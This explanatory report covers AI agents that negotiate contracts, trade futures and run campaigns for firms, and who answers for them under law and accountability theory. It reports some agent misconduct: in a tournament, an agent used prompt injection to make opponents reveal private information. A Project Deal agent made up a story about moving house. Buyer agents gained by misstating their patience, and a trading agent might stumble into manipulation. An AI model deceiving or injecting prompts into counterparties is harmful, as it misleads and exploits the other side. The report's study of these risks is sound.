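# AI agents that negotiate, trade and influence opinion for firms, and who answers for them

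## What does it mean for an AI system to act for a firm?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending offers or placing orders, without a person approving each one. Most current AI agents run on large language models, which produce text in response to text. A firm that asks such a model about a steel contract gets advice. If the firm also gives the model an email account, access to its purchasing system and an instruction to renew the contract, the model may place the order itself. Firms now use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, trade, set prices and write political messages, and it is not always clear who answers for the results.

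There is no single agreed definition of an AI agent, though the official ones overlap. The OECD's explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, using tools as needed to reach a given goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents.

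### From an instruction to a signed order

Suppose a maker of water heaters has an AI agent renegotiate its steel contracts. The firm is the agent's deployer, because it puts the software to work, and its principal, because the software acts on the firm's behalf. The firm gives the agent a mandate, meaning a goal, limits and permissions. In this case, the agent must secure 1,000 tonnes of sheet steel, pay no more than $900 a tonne, and refer any order above $1 million to the purchasing manager.

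Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published one of the fuller official descriptions of what such a system contains. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists a model, written instructions, a memory, tools that connect the model to other systems, controls on what the agent may do, and a log of what it did. To use the tools the agent also needs credentials, such as a login to the firm's email and authority in its ordering system. These parts work together in a loop:

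1. An event starts the agent. The present contract has 60 days to run, and the supplier has emailed a renewal price of $940 a tonne.
2. The agent's control software, which developers call orchestration code, gathers the firm's instructions, the supplier's email, notes from earlier talks and a list of available tools. It passes all of this to the model as text.
3. The model outputs a next step, for example a request to use the email tool to send a counter-offer of $860.
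4. The control software checks the request against the agent's permissions. If the check passes, the software sends the email from the firm's account and logs the action.
5. The supplier offers $885 a tonne for the full 1,000 tonnes. This reply goes back to the model together with the earlier exchange, and the loop starts again.

On the next pass, the price is under the $900 ceiling and the total, $885,000, is under $1 million, so the model outputs a request to sign. The control software attaches the firm's electronic signature, and the order goes out without any employee having read it.

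The model in this loop only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into an offer or a contract. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore criticises legal definitions that fail to distinguish a model's ability from an agent's design. It argues that an agent's autonomy comes from instructions, access permissions and orchestration code, so lawmakers who look only at the model will miss what makes the agent autonomous.

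How the firm sets the $900 ceiling affects how reliably it holds. If the firm writes the ceiling into the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow it but may misread it or stop following it in a long exchange. If the firm builds the ceiling into its ordering system, the system blocks any order above it, whatever the model outputs. IMDA advises firms to prefer built-in limits for this reason. The supplier sees only an email from the firm's address, not the instructions or the ordering system.

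### How much the firm delegates

Engineers have for decades graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving. Four levels are enough for AI agents that act for firms, and they are close to those IMDA uses.

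| Level of delegation | Who does what | In the steel negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software proposes, and a person decides and acts | The software drafts a counter-offer, and the purchasing manager edits and sends it |
| Action after approval | The software carries out each significant step once a person approves it | The software sends an offer when the manager clicks "approve" |
| Action within limits | The AI agent acts alone inside set limits and asks permission beyond them | The AI agent signs orders up to $1 million and refers larger ones |
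| Review afterwards | The AI agent acts alone, and a person checks the record later | The AI agent signs every order, and the manager audits the contracts each month |

A firm does not have to delegate more to an agent just because the underlying model is more capable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They describe an imaginary agent handling the same research request at five levels of autonomy, keeping its model and tools fixed and changing only the user's role. At the third level, the agent asks the user what the final report should look like. At the fourth, it picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. At the fifth, it delivers the report, and the user can only read a log or use an emergency off-switch. If they are right, the firm chooses how much to delegate, and a court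 or regulator can ask it to justify that choice.

Besides autonomy, a firm gives an agent what IMDA calls an "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that runs all night unsupervised is very autonomous, but it is nearly harmless if it can only use a calculator. An agent that can sign contracts deserves more care, even if it often asks permission.

The stated level may differ from the level in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. A manager who approves 200 offers a day without opening them has in effect moved from approving offers in advance to reviewing them afterwards, if at all.

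Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products in their index are platforms on which business agents, once deployed, can respond to a trigger such as a new email and finish the task with no human involvement. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. The index relies on public documents up to the end of 2025 and excludes in-house and specialised systems, so a bank's own trading agent would not appear in it.

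Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that most agent actions were low-risk and reversible. Only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to outside recipients. But most of the usage studied was software engineering, whereas an agent that bargains or campaigns does its job by messaging outsiders. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint.

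### What older trading and pricing programs did differently

Long before language models, software acted for firms without anyone approving each action. A conventional trading program might follow a rule such as "if copper falls below a set price, buy ten contracts". A programmer wrote the rule, and the same market data always produces the same order, so an investigator can trace a bad trade to a line of code.

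An agent built on a language model has to interpret instructions written in ordinary language. It can negotiate terms that nobody listed in advance, such as delivery dates or penalty clauses, and it may respond differently to the same message on different occasions. It reads the other side's messages in the same stream of text as the firm's instructions, so a supplier's email can steer it by honest persuasion or by hidden commands, an attack known as prompt injection. IMDA accepts that a firm will find it harder to account for actions that emerge from such interactions than for actions that follow fixed logic.

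The difference is one of degree. Some older pricing programs learned from data instead of following written rules, and IMDA observes that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. US law anticipated part of the problem in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records without review by an individual at the time. The definition applies however the program reaches its decisions, and the law firm Baker McKenzie considers it broad enough for modern AI agents.

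### The legal agent and the other parties in the chain

The word "agent" has an older, different meaning in law, where it refers to a person or company with legal authority to act for another, such as an estate agent who negotiates the purchase of a house. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that under US common law such an agent owes the principal (the party it acts for) a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to act in the principal's best interests and one of the strictest duties in law. The agent's authority can come from an express agreement or from the circumstances. It can also be "apparent", when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal.

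Software is not a legal entity, so in Stern and Greenwood's account it cannot enter an agreement in its own right or bear liability. They add that the company providing an AI agent might itself be the customer's legal agent, depending on the terms of service and who operates the system. Whether courts should treat the software as if it were a legal agent is still disputed.

The steel order involves several parties. A model developer trained the language model. An agent vendor built a product on top of it, with tools, safeguards and a screen for setting limits. The water-heater maker deployed that product, and its purchasing manager wrote the mandate and is supposed to read the logs. The steel supplier is the counterparty. Members of the public who never dealt with the agent are also affected, from households that buy water heaters to voters who read the firm's political messages.

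One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer. More often, different companies share the work. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Staufer and colleagues describe the business agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, with neither fully controlling or seeing what the other contributes. The vendor cannot foresee every use, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's underlying behavior.

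The supplier and the public usually know less than either. For 21 of the 30 agents, the index found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the deployer.

### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" as a loose word for good conduct. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower meaning that can be checked against facts. At its core is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct", which an actor owes to a particular forum. A forum may be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a superior. The relationship runs through three stages:

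- The actor must inform the forum about what it did and, where things went wrong, explain and justify it.
- The forum can question the actor, about both the adequacy of the information and the legitimacy of the conduct.
- The forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined reputation.

The consequences need not follow in every case, but for Bovens the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because a firm could publish every log its steel agent produces and still face no one with the standing to ask about them. The forum does not have to be the actor's principal. For example, a court can call the water-heater maker to account even though the court never delegated anything to the firm.

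Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the "problem of many hands" he describes also applies to firms. When a decision passes through many people, outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what. Forums often respond by holding the organisation responsible as a whole, so they don't have to find the guilty individual. In a firm with AI agents, decisions also pass through software and outside vendors, and forums can hold the firm responsible in the same way.

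An accountability gap is a harm or wrong for which at least one element of accountability is missing: an identifiable person or firm to call to account, someone obliged to explain, a forum able to judge, or a sanction or duty to repair the damage. The element may be missing in law, because no rule covers the case, or in practice, because the victim cannot discover that an AI agent was involved or cannot afford to sue. A bad outcome alone is not a gap. If an agent signs a contract to buy steel and the price drops a week later, the firm has made a poor purchase, and its managers can explain it to the owners in the usual way.

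Opinions differ on how common accountability gaps are. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named "accountability gaps" among the risks of AI agents when it announced joint guidance with five other US and allied agencies. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the emerging US law as generally placing accountability on the people and companies behind the agent. Philosophers debate related "responsibility gaps", in which nobody seems to deserve the blame for what a machine did.

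### Three AI agents at one firm

The water-heater maker runs two AI agents besides the one that buys steel, and each of the three is a hard case for a different part of this definition.

The steel agent deals with a known supplier under a contract. Suppose it misreads its mandate and signs at $960 a tonne, or promises to buy from no one else for five years. The supplier has no reason to doubt an order from the firm's own account. Does the deal bind the firm, and can the firm recover any loss from the agent's vendor?

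The second agent hedges the price of copper, which the firm needs for its pipes and fittings. It buys futures, contracts that fix the price now for copper delivered months later, so that a sudden rise does not wipe out the firm's profit. It trades in an anonymous market. The law treats some acts as fraud or manipulation only if they were done with scienter, meaning knowledge or intent. If the agent finds a pattern of orders that misleads other traders, and no employee wanted or foresaw it, who had scienter?

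The third agent campaigns against a proposed rule that would require new water heaters to use less energy. It drafts comments to the regulator, writes social media posts and tailors messages to individual voters. Some of these could appear to be the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens, which would make the campaign astroturfing. Nobody has signed a contract with the firm or lost a measurable sum, and many readers will never learn who was behind the messages. Must the firm disclose its role, and to whom would it have to answer?

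## How well do AI agents negotiate for a firm?

Large companies have let software bargain with their suppliers since at least 2021, mostly over contracts too small to be worth a human buyer's time. Firms and software vendors report savings from these negotiations, but they rarely publish enough to show what a person would have achieved. Researchers instead have AI agents negotiate with each other over invented contracts or household goods, where they can calculate how good a deal each agent got. In those experiments, the better models nearly always reach a deal and seldom agree to one that loses money, but the share of the gains they secure is far less predictable.

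### Small contracts at Walmart and Honeywell

Most of the public record concerns Pactum, a Californian company that sells negotiating software to large buyers. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, described how the software works. A customer such as Walmart states the terms it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade against each other, and which limits the software may not cross. A chatbot then asks questions to learn the supplier's preferences, and looks for the package worth most to the customer that the supplier would still accept.

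The software is meant for the "long tail" of suppliers, whose many small contracts nobody at a big company has time to renegotiate. Walmart piloted it in Canada for goods and services it does not resell, such as carts and fleet services. According to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply-chain association ASCM, Walmart reached agreement with 64% of the participating suppliers, against a goal of 20%. An agreement took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% and got longer to pay its bills. Later figures from a company release, cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, put the share of suppliers agreeing at 68% and the average saving at 3%.

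Part of this gain comes at the suppliers' expense, since a supplier that waits longer for its money is in effect lending to Walmart. But the alternative was usually no negotiation, so even a small saving can be worthwhile. Under one of its 2021 price plans, Pactum charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. Leaving aside the annual charge, a saving of 1.5% covers the $600 fee on a contract of $40,000 and the $6,500 fee on a contract of about $433,000.

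Honeywell, an American industrial company, has since used the software for more than 2,500 negotiations covering over $500 million of spending, or roughly $200,000 each, according to Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale*. About 80% of the suppliers contacted took part, and one negotiation saved $65,000 with no buyer involved. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 50 large customers with combined spending of $55 billion, and typical cost reductions of 1 to 7%. All these figures come from the vendor, which chooses which customers to write about. None of them measures the software against a human buyer, or even an email, making the same request to similar suppliers.

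Customers differ in how much they delegate. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises that customers set rules and thresholds before launch and that anything outside them goes to the customer's staff.

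Suppliers have mixed feelings about negotiating with software. Pactum reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. Kahn pointed out that many of them had previously had little attention from any human at Walmart, so the software did not have to be very good for them to prefer it. Suppliers that do not yet have a buyer's business often suspect that the buyer is using automated negotiation only to put pressure on its current supplier, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*.

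The early Walmart results also predate the language models that agents now run on. In most of these deals the software negotiated with a person, whereas in nearly all the controlled research AI agents negotiate with each other.

### How patience divides a bargain

An agent's performance is easier to judge if we know what a good result would be. If a tonne of steel is worth $900 to the water-heater maker and costs the supplier $840 to make, any price in between leaves both better off. The total gain from the deal, called the surplus, is $60 a tonne, or $60,000 on the full 1,000 tonnes. The price only determines how the two split it.

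In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational sides would divide such a surplus if each knew everything about the other. The sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. A side's patience is the fraction of the value left to it after one more round, so a side with a patience of 0.9 loses 10% per round.

The firm's patience is d1 and the supplier's is d2. The firm gets a share x when it makes the offer, and the supplier gets a share y when it makes the offer.

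1. If the supplier refuses the firm's offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth d2·y to it now. The firm therefore offers exactly d2·y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y.
2. The same reasoning applies when the supplier makes the offer, so y = 1 − d1·x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2·(1 − d1·x), and solving for x gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

If both sides have a patience of 0.9 and the firm makes the first offer, its share of the surplus is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and the price is about $868. If the firm's patience rises to 0.95 and the supplier's stays at 0.9, the firm's share is 0.1/0.145, or about 69%, and the price falls to about $859. The steel is worth the same in both cases, and the firm gets more of the surplus only because it loses less by waiting.

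In this model, the supplier accepts the first offer, so no value is lost to delay. By contrast, the agent in the earlier example haggled before signing at $885. It stayed within its mandate but got only a quarter of the surplus.

### Nine models and one supply contract

Because real buyers and sellers do not know everything about each other, Liang and Xu (2026) used a harder game with private information in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A buyer who expects high demand therefore has a reason to pretend that it is low. The two sides alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can send messages with their offers.

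Liang and Xu ran 9,840 of these negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompt gave each agent the cost, the resale price, both sides' patience and the formula for its own profit, and told it to reject any deal that would lose money. Liang and Xu compared the outcomes with the game's Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and revises those beliefs logically after every offer.

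In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model bargained against a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium.

| | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus captured | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
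| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | none |

If one takes the patience numbers literally, the delay from the extra rounds reduces the surplus by 21 to 34%. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, because two language models can exchange offers in seconds. The loss would become real for a firm if each counter-offer had to wait for the purchasing manager's approval.

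The loss-making deals are more worrying, since every agent had an explicit instruction to refuse them. Nearly all came from two older models that answer without first working through the problem step by step. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such a deal in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Google's baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason in steps, had a rate of 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's arithmetic is harder because it has to estimate revenue under uncertain demand, while a seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs. Because the two worst models were also the oldest, the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

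Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, saw similar failures in a consumer setting. They had agents built on nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Some buyers' agents spent more than the budget, and some paid above the retail price they had seen at the start. Some sellers' agents sold below cost. Other pairs kept bargaining without reaching a deal.

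These models are now well out of date, and GPT-3.5 was old even then. OpenAI and Google have also released newer flagships than the ones Liang and Xu tested, so the 19.2% should not be read as the failure rate of a current top model. It may still be a fair warning to a firm that runs thousands of small negotiations and picks an old or cheap model to save money. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that commercial systems have, and an automatic profit check would catch most of these deals before anyone signed.

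### Who gets the larger share

The patience written into the prompt also affected the split most in this harder game. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, the buyers' agents got 71% of the surplus. When those values were swapped, they got 40%. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%, so the results moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split. That tendency would benefit an impatient firm at a patient firm's expense.

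Liang and Xu compared patience with three other factors: the strength of the model, the buyer's type of demand and who made the first offer. Together, the four factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. A firm could expect patience to shift its average result over many contracts, but could not use it to predict a particular deal.

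In Rubinstein's game, a player's patience reflects how much it really loses by waiting. A firm that uses an AI agent can write any patience figure into the prompt, and Liang and Xu tested whether it would earn more by writing a false one. When the true value was 0.9, every seller model did best on average with the true figure, but five of the nine buyer models did better if the prompt understated the firm's patience. GPT-5-mini, for example, earned more as a buyer at 0.7. The other side always learned the number from its own prompt and had no reason to doubt it, which is unrealistic. A real supplier would have to guess how urgently the water-heater maker needs steel.

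Results also varied by the company that made the model. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% for Google's Gemini models and 40% for OpenAI's. The order was the same when Liang and Xu banned messages and allowed only numbers. They do not know why, but training data and the companies' methods of refining their models are both possible explanations.

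A firm could mistake Qwen3-Max's softness as a seller for strength as a buyer, because the buyer got 91% of the surplus when the model played itself. When it sold to flagship models from the other two companies, it kept only 27%. Gemini-3-Pro, which split the surplus almost evenly when it played itself, did best in these mixed pairings, taking 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It typically opened by claiming more than four-fifths of the surplus. GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its costs and waited for the next offer.

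### Whether a stronger model gets a better deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded for 69 of its employees, who offered their own belongings and had a budget of $100 each. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted the items, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

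Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

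The participants did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. This matters for accountability because a manager who thinks a deal was fair has no reason to ask for an explanation. A firm can find an order above its price ceiling in the log, but the log won't show the $10 a tonne that a better agent would have saved.

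Project Deal was a friendly market among colleagues at the company that makes the model. The sums were small, and nobody's job depended on the outcome. The agents also did things that a purchasing department would not want. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another made up a story about moving house.

The experiment compared two Claude models, so it could show only that a stronger model beats a weaker one from the same company. Liang and Xu found the same with GPT-5.2, which did better than GPT-5-mini as both a buyer and a seller. It earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. The pattern did not hold across companies in their results, where the highly capable Qwen3-Max did worse as a seller than either of its rivals.

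Zhu and colleagues did find a clear advantage for stronger models across OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, and within the Qwen family larger models got better deals than smaller ones. The models they tested varied much more in ability than Liang and Xu's three flagships. Plausibly, a big gap in capability decides the outcome, while bargaining style matters more between models of similar strength.

*LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four language models and reports that better models did not negotiate better. People adapted to the situation and to their opponent, whereas the models stuck to positions at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, whatever their bargaining power. Four models is a small sample, and the result is hard to reconcile with Project Deal and Liang and Xu's pairings, which both found an advantage for the stronger model when only the model changed. Still,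 it suggests that a firm should not infer bargaining skill from a model's general test scores. Liang and Xu advise simulating the particular pairing before delegating.

### What the instructions change

In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had participants write instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, which then negotiated on their behalf. All the agents used the same AI system, yet outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. When the researchers matched the agents with different opponents, an agent's results depended on who had written its instructions, often more than on shared information or code. They call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goals "machine fluency", as the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) explains.

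The participants in *Agentic Interactions* (2025) bargained over cars. Notes from a seminar on the study say that bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones give richer instructions. A firm can still follow IMDA's advice to give agents hard limits by keeping the $900 ceiling in its ordering system and using the prompt to explain what it wants, such as how much it cares about delivery dates or what it would accept in exchange for a longer contract.

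Stating a spending limit in the prompt may even raise the price a firm pays. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents with large budgets gave in more readily, although they had been told to get the lowest possible price. Agents with smaller budgets won significantly bigger discounts on the same products. An agent told it may spend $900 a tonne could be quicker to accept $885.

The style of an agent's messages also matters, at least in the largest tournament so far. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries in February 2025 to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Liang and Xu report that the 2026 version of the study included 182,812 negotiations and 286 people who wrote prompts.

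Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they kept the other side talking until they had a deal, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would win. Dominant agents were good at claiming value when they reached an agreement, but more of their negotiations ended without one. These are correlations between prompts and results, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other respects. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating anyway. Many of the small suppliers who negotiate with Walmart's software may be in that position.

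The overall winner instructed its agent to work through goals, trade-offs and the other side's priorities before making an offer. One of the agents best at claiming value used prompt injection to make opponents reveal private information. A human buyer would probably refuse if a supplier asked for the firm's price ceiling in this way, but a language model may comply. Models have changed since February 2025, but Walsh reports that agents remain vulnerable unless their makers build in resistance.

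In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions made little difference. Some participants had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more for an item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it paid no less than other buyers. One possible reason is that Anthropic built each agent's prompt from an interview that Claude conducted, which would have evened out differences in people's skill at writing prompts. The participants in the other two studies wrote their own prompts.

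When an AI agent makes a bad deal for a firm, the person who wrote its prompt is part of the explanation. If the steel agent overpays, a board or an auditor can ask who wrote its mandate and whether anyone tested it first. The purchasing manager would mislead them by blaming only the AI.

### Advisers, delegates and go-betweens

It is still unclear how the agents compare with people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same trading games. The statistical programs earned the most, although the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar totals, but the models traded more conservatively. A firm that wants to maximise its gain in a well-defined game might therefore do better with a specialised program,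 though a language model can also discuss contract terms such as a penalty clause.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with more than 200 participants, offered AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated in the person's place. Participants preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better results with the delegate (cited in Yang and Nyarko, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, 2026).

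In Yang and Nyarko's own experiment, the AI instead served both sides as a neutral go-between. They call this role an information fiduciary, a third party that receives each side's secrets and may not use them against the side that disclosed them. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain on their own. In half of the experiment, that deal stood. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

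Negotiators have more reason to be open once they have a deal. While the price is undecided, a steel supplier that is short of cash will hide this, because the buyer could use it to push for a discount. Once they agree on $885, the supplier can safely tell the go-between that it would like payment within ten days. The buyer may agree in return for something it values, such as deliveries on Mondays. If either side rejects the proposal, the original deal still holds.

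Both sides accepted the revised contract in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The new contracts left the price unchanged in 73 cases. They added terms that most people had never discussed, such as payment dates, who would handle the domain transfer, and assurances about the domain's ownership. Fewer than one in six of the original deals contained any terms besides the price. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7 with the go-between and 4.90 without it.

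Yang and Nyarko measured how satisfied people felt, not how much the new terms were worth to them. Some of the improvement may have come from the attention people got by being interviewed, which the comparison group was not, or from hearing that the offer was good for both sides. The stakes were a bonus of up to $3, and the study used GPT-4.1, which is no longer a recent model.

A commercial version would also raise a question of loyalty. Critics of information fiduciaries, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, argue that a for-profit platform cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this is less of a problem for a go-between that serves two people in a single transaction and makes no money from what they disclose. A vendor could not give a small supplier the same assurance if its regular customer were the large buyer and it took a percentage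 of that buyer's savings.

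## What happens when AI agents trade in financial markets?

An exchange matches orders in a fraction of a second, so a mistaken order can become a binding trade before anyone has looked at it, whereas a supplier that receives an odd offer can query it before signing. Large financial firms use AI agents widely but seldom let them decide trades, while at least one retail broker now offers trading agents to millions of customers. Regulators already require limits on automated orders, which can stop a program that floods the market. The limits are weaker against an agent that breaks the law in trades of ordinary size, or against thousands of agents that sell at the same moment.

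### From a fixed rule to a trading plan

Suppose the water-heater maker needs 500 tonnes of copper over the next six months and wants futures to cover between half and four-fifths of it. Each contract covers 25 tonnes, so the firm should hold between 10 and 16 contracts. A fixed trading algorithm could buy two contracts on the first trading day of each month, for a total of 12. It would make the same purchases even if there were a strike at a copper mine.

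An agent built on a language model goes through the same loop as the steel agent. It reads that miners in Chile have voted to strike, concludes that copper may become scarce, and plans to buy eight contracts now. It chooses the price and decides whether to send one order or several. If the union settles the next morning, the agent may change the plan. The agent can respond to events nobody wrote a rule for, but the firm can no longer predict its orders, and a false news report could cause it to trade.

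Language models take seconds to make a decision, while the fastest trading programs act in millionths of a second. Agents built on these models are therefore better suited to choosing which assets to hold than to competing on speed, and they can pass their orders to a conventional algorithm to execute.

### How much trading firms delegate

The best recent figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions about agents, 80% had deployed them and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within the coming year, for tasks such as executing trades or starting payments.

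The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, but press reports are consistent with their answers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the Financial Times. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. Large US banks are giving agents roles in trading and treasury departments, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026), but an agent can have such a role without choosing any trades.

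Private investors can already delegate more to AI agents than most banks do. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system, and by late September more than 150,000 had signed up, according to Robinhood (2026). It then announced a built-in agent that can analyse the market, build a strategy and trade for the customer around the clock. Customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

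Other US institutions are keeping outside agents away from customers' accounts. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as a customer, and plans a controlled connection through which an outside model could read balances and research but not move money. Citigroup also bars outside agents from logging in. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has warned that customers who let such an agent into their accounts must take responsibility for that choice. The Chinese financial newswire 财联社 reports these positions in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, considers liability and compensation for agents' transactions unresolved, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

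### Returns and errors in trading tests

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost about 31%, Grok 4 about 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57% and GPT-5 about 63%. The combined $60,000 had fallen to about $43,000.

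One short run in a volatile market can't separate skill from luck, especially when the models could trade with borrowed money. The models also received only numerical market data, so the contest did not test how they respond to news. The errors Nof1 saw while preparing the contest are more informative. Several models read a series of prices in the wrong order even though the prompt explained the order, and some traded so often that fees wiped out their gains. A firm could spot the excessive fees in its account statement, but a trade based on misread prices would look like an ordinary bad decision.

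*StockBench* (2025) tested agents on work closer to an investment manager's job. The agents received daily prices, company accounts and news, and traded shares in large US companies in a simulation covering four months of 2025. Most failed to beat the return from buying the shares at the start and holding them, although several did better. The researchers chose recent months because a model tested on older data may have learned during training what happened next.

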